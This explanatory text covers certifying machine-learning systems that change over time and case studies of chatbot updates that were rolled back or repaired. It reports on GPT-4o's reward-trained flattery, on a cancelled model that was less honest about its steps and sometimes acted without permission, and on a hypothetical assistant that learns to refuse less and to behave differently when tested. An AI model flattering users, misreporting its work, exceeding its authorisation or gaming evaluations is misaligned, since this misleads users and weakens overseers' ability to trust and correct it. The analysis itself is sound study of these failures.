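Under both the FDA and EU rules, acceptable changes are decided in advance. Some certification researchers instead want the certificate to change with the system. *Towards Certification of Machine Learning-Based Distributed Systems Behavior* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) starts from an earlier problem with online services. By the early 2010s, an application could combine different services each time it ran, so a certificate based on one test soon described a combination no longer in use. Researchers responded with certificates that depended on monitoring and repeated checks during operation.

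Such a certificate consists of a property, the thing that has it, and the procedure for collecting evidence. For the patient monitor, these might be a sensitivity of at least 87%, the installed version of the software, and a test on recent episodes. The certifier could repeat the test after each update or at set intervals, and withdraw the certificate if the result was too low.

For machine learning, Anisetti and colleagues propose collecting evidence separately on the training data, the training process and the finished model. They illustrate this with a malware detector that should withstand evasion. A check of the training data found no poisoned samples. The training process failed its check because it lacked adversarial training, one of two required protective techniques. The finished model passed, catching 96% of altered malware against a requirement of 95%.

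An operator who tested only the finished model would not have learned about the missing adversarial training, and the same process might produce a weaker model at the next update. The 96% is also a narrow pass. If the test used 500 samples, for example, the lower 95% confidence bound would be about 94.5%, below the requirement. Like PROSAC, the test covers only the attacks that the certifier tried.

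Anisetti and colleagues say that certification should follow a model throughout its life and guide its changes so that it keeps the required properties, but they leave the method to future work and do not test repeated certification of a learning model. Re-verification also has to wait for evidence. On the hospital ward, where survival takes 14 days to confirm, a certificate based on outcomes would remain in force for at least two weeks after a sudden change made it false.

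## Language-model services that were rolled back or repaired

Companies can generally update a chatbot without asking an authority first, and they do so often. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, in its first year. A chatbot's answers depend on the model's weights, the software that runs the model, and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the company places before each conversation. When the answers get worse, the company has to find out which of these changed, because restoring old weights fixes only a fault in the weights.

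### An update that flattered users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model endorsed users' doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. One user reported on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos* (2026). OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million.

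OpenAI explained the cause in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how memory and newer data were used. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

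Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.58, if approval counts for 20% of the total, but the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65, if approval counts for 50%.

Before the release, OpenAI's tests on stored questions generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and had not told the testers to look for it, so it released the update based on the good results. The user trial was a weak check on this update because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had helped train the model. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in such a trial.

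OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it had enough evidence to act, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The whole episode lasted about five days.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let volunteers try some models early, and to block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability even when user trials look good.

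### Three faults in the software that runs Claude

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had gotten worse. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and found three separate faults, which it described in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). All three were in the serving system, the software and computers that run the models.

| Fault | Known extent | Repair |
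|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model from 5 August, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | Corrected routing, from 4 September |
| A wrong setting produced stray characters, such as Thai words in English answers | Three models, from 25 August to 2 September at the latest | Rollback of the setting |
| A fault in choosing the next word | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5 and suspected for two other models | Rollback of the code from 4 September, then a more exact method |

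The third fault affected the last step in producing text. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the serving software picks one at random from the most likely. On some chips, Anthropic found the most likely tokens with a fast approximate method that sometimes returned completely wrong results. For example, if a model correctly gives "Paris" 90%, "Lyon" 6% and "Nice" 4%, but the software drops "Paris", the answer becomes "Lyon" 60% of the time.

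In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software occasionally dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause, but the workaround had been hiding a second, deeper fault.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the results were too noisy. The first fault would initially have lowered Sonnet 4's overall accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points, even if every misrouted answer had been wrong. Narrowing Hoeffding's margin of error to that size takes about 23,400 labelled answers at 95% confidence. Testing each group of servers separately would require far fewer, because one group would do clearly worse than the others.

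The harm was also uneven, which the average did not show. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one request sent to the wrong servers. After that, the user's next requests were likely to go to the same servers. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

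Restoring older weights would not have helped, because the older model would have run on the same faulty servers. In OpenAI's case, reverting the server software would not have removed the flattery, because training had put it into the weights. An operator who doesn't know whether the fault is in the weights or the serving system can run the current weights on a separate system that is known to work. If the answers improve, the fault is in the serving system.

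### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Changes to the software around a model can also make a service worse, even when the weights and servers are not at fault. In March and April 2026, users again complained about Claude Code, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the tool (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). Developers who used the same models directly saw no decline.

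On 4 March, Anthropic reduced its models' default amount of reasoning before answering, to shorten long waits. Its tests had shown a slight loss of quality, which it judged acceptable. Users disagreed, and it reversed the change on 7 April. The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to delete a model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour's break. A programming error made the tool delete it again at every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.

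The third change was an instruction in the system prompt to keep answers short. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and found no problem, but after the release it ran a broader set of tests, and performance fell by 3% in one of them. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April, four days after adding it. The company now tests every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model and requires more of its staff to use the public version of the tool.

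Some outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become quicker to edit code without first studying it, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ (2026) reports that these symptoms closely match Anthropic's account, although the account does not confirm every claim. Fortune (2026) reports that some users remained distrustful, and that one told Anthropic they did not believe it had found all the problems.

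### Problems that a rollback does not solve

A rollback works only if an earlier version lacks the fault. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. OpenAI's account, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), traces the mentions to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal favoured metaphors with creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of those mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of the service.

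The habit also spread to answers without the personality, probably because developers reused some of the model's own answers as training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and had the habit too. OpenAI suppressed the habit in its coding tool by adding an instruction to the prompt. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a model could pass on a dangerous habit in the same way.

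A repair can also make a model worse in other ways. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in ChatGPT's free version, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. The new version's scores also fell from 27.2 to 22.8 on difficult health questions and from 51.7 to 48.7 on mental-health conversations. OpenAI published these declines but no comparative figures for flattery, so outsiders can't judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

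In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before release after finding that it was less inclined to cut corners than GPT-6 Astra but also less honest about which steps it had taken. It also sometimes acted without permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the company's standard for staying within its authorisation. OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o episode to block releases over this kind of behaviour.

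### What stood behind the repaired versions

As far as OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts show, none of the restored or repaired services was certified in any of the three senses. The companies relied on their own tests, users' reports and, after a rollback, experience with the earlier version. For GPT-4o, that experience was not entirely reassuring, because OpenAI's staff had been discussing the model's risk of sycophancy for some time before the April update.

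OpenAI could have obtained a statistical certificate by having raters check a random sample of answers for sycophancy. The raters would first have needed an agreed definition of sycophancy, and the company would have needed to set the highest rate of sycophantic answers it would accept in a released model.

Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. In June, however, it secretly limited its Fable 5 model's answers to some requests about building advanced language models, according to *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. The limits affected about 0.03% of traffic, so an outside test would have been unlikely to detect them. Anthropic withdrew them on 10 June, after two days, and later called the secrecy a mistake.

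Even a thorough evaluation covers only the version tested. OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, but it published the evaluation, an *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), 24 days later. From August 2026, two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol were in use under the same name. The newer one ran in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and the July version in OpenAI's tools for work and programming, so *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes them by month.

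### How continual learning would make this harder

OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update because it knew when the weights had changed and had kept the previous ones. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a January 2026 post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considered what would happen if a model's weights changed continuously during use. Chatbots already remember facts about their users by storing text that an operator can delete, but nobody has a reliable way to delete one harmful pattern from a model's weights.

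The post's example is a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. When it refuses a request, some users object that they are security professionals. Many are telling the truth, so the assistant learns that giving in usually satisfies people, and it gradually refuses less. A criminal who gets working malware is also satisfied, so the assistant can't learn from user approval whom to refuse. Thumbs-up ratings exposed the same weakness in GPT-4o, but here no single release would mark the start of the problem. The assistant might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them than in ordinary use.

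This is a thought experiment. The post says that continual learning at scale had not reached the most advanced models and was probably still some way off.

Stephanie Chan (2025) made a similar argument in her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* She added that safety testing and the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to behave well are too expensive to repeat constantly. In one of her hypothetical cases, each of the 500 largest US companies has its own model that updates every minute, which would create 720,000 new versions a day.

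### Safety training that later training removes

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, is a limited form of continual learning, but it can still undo safety training. Chan quotes a study that found this effect even with harmless, commonly used datasets. She also cites Jack Morris, who in 2025 trained GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, on a small collection of web text. The model went back to behaving much like a base model, which continues text but hasn't been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Chan gives no failure rates, so her examples show that fine-tuning can undo safety training but not how often it does.

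In a later version of the talk, she says catastrophic forgetting is now less of a problem, because large models have more capacity and developers can replay old data or train a small set of added weights. Added weights also make rollback easier, since the developer can remove them and keep the original model. But most of these methods work for a single round of training, and she does not think they amount to continual learning.

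Chan suggests that solving catastrophic forgetting in the right way could also preserve a model's safety training. This would help if a model had lost its trained refusals. In the GPT-4o update, however, the reward signals trained the model to flatter users. A method that preserves old behaviour would have prevented this only if OpenAI had listed honest disagreement among the behaviours to protect, and OpenAI was not testing for sycophancy at the time.

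### Checkpoints, repeated tests and limits on change

The most cautious option is to let a copy of the model learn, save frozen checkpoints of it at intervals, and release each checkpoint only after testing it. People then use the same model that was tested, but they have to wait for improvements. The operator should compare each checkpoint with the original model as well as the latest version, as the FDA recommends for medical devices, and has to keep old checkpoints ready for use. OpenAI generally retires models that are two generations old to free computing power, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026).

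Testing the live model repeatedly would allow faster updates, but Chan warns that the model may adapt to the tests, especially if it learns from its interactions with the testers. Testing a frozen copy prevents this, but developers could still gradually favour updates that suit the tests, so they would need new questions from time to time.

Some checks that need less compute could run all the time. A separate classifier can screen conversations while the main model changes. Chan reports that probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal signals, do about as well as language-model classifiers with a fraction of the compute. However, a probe trained on last month's weights might misclassify this month's signals. Chan also suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether answers stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a chatbot should judge an essay the same way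 whether or not the user claims to have written it. This test can be run without knowing the correct answer, but a chatbot that praises every essay would pass. Chan says that nobody had yet applied these methods to models that learn continually, and that the methods would probably not be enough.

The Oxford Martin post proposes limiting how far a model may move from its evaluated state before someone has to test it again. This distance is hard to measure because a small change to an important weight can matter more than a large change elsewhere. The safe regions of weights described earlier avoid this problem by limiting behaviour directly, but their proofs covered only small networks or a large model's last layer. The post also suggests keeping safety behaviour in a part of the model that does not learn, although in current models the same weights produce both safety behaviour and other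 skills.

One ambitious proposal is to identify the internal mechanisms that make a model refuse requests and check after each update that they still work. This could give an earlier warning than testing the model's answers and would not require trying every possible request. Current methods for finding these mechanisms assume that the weights stay fixed, so researchers would first have to learn how to follow a mechanism through thousands of updates.
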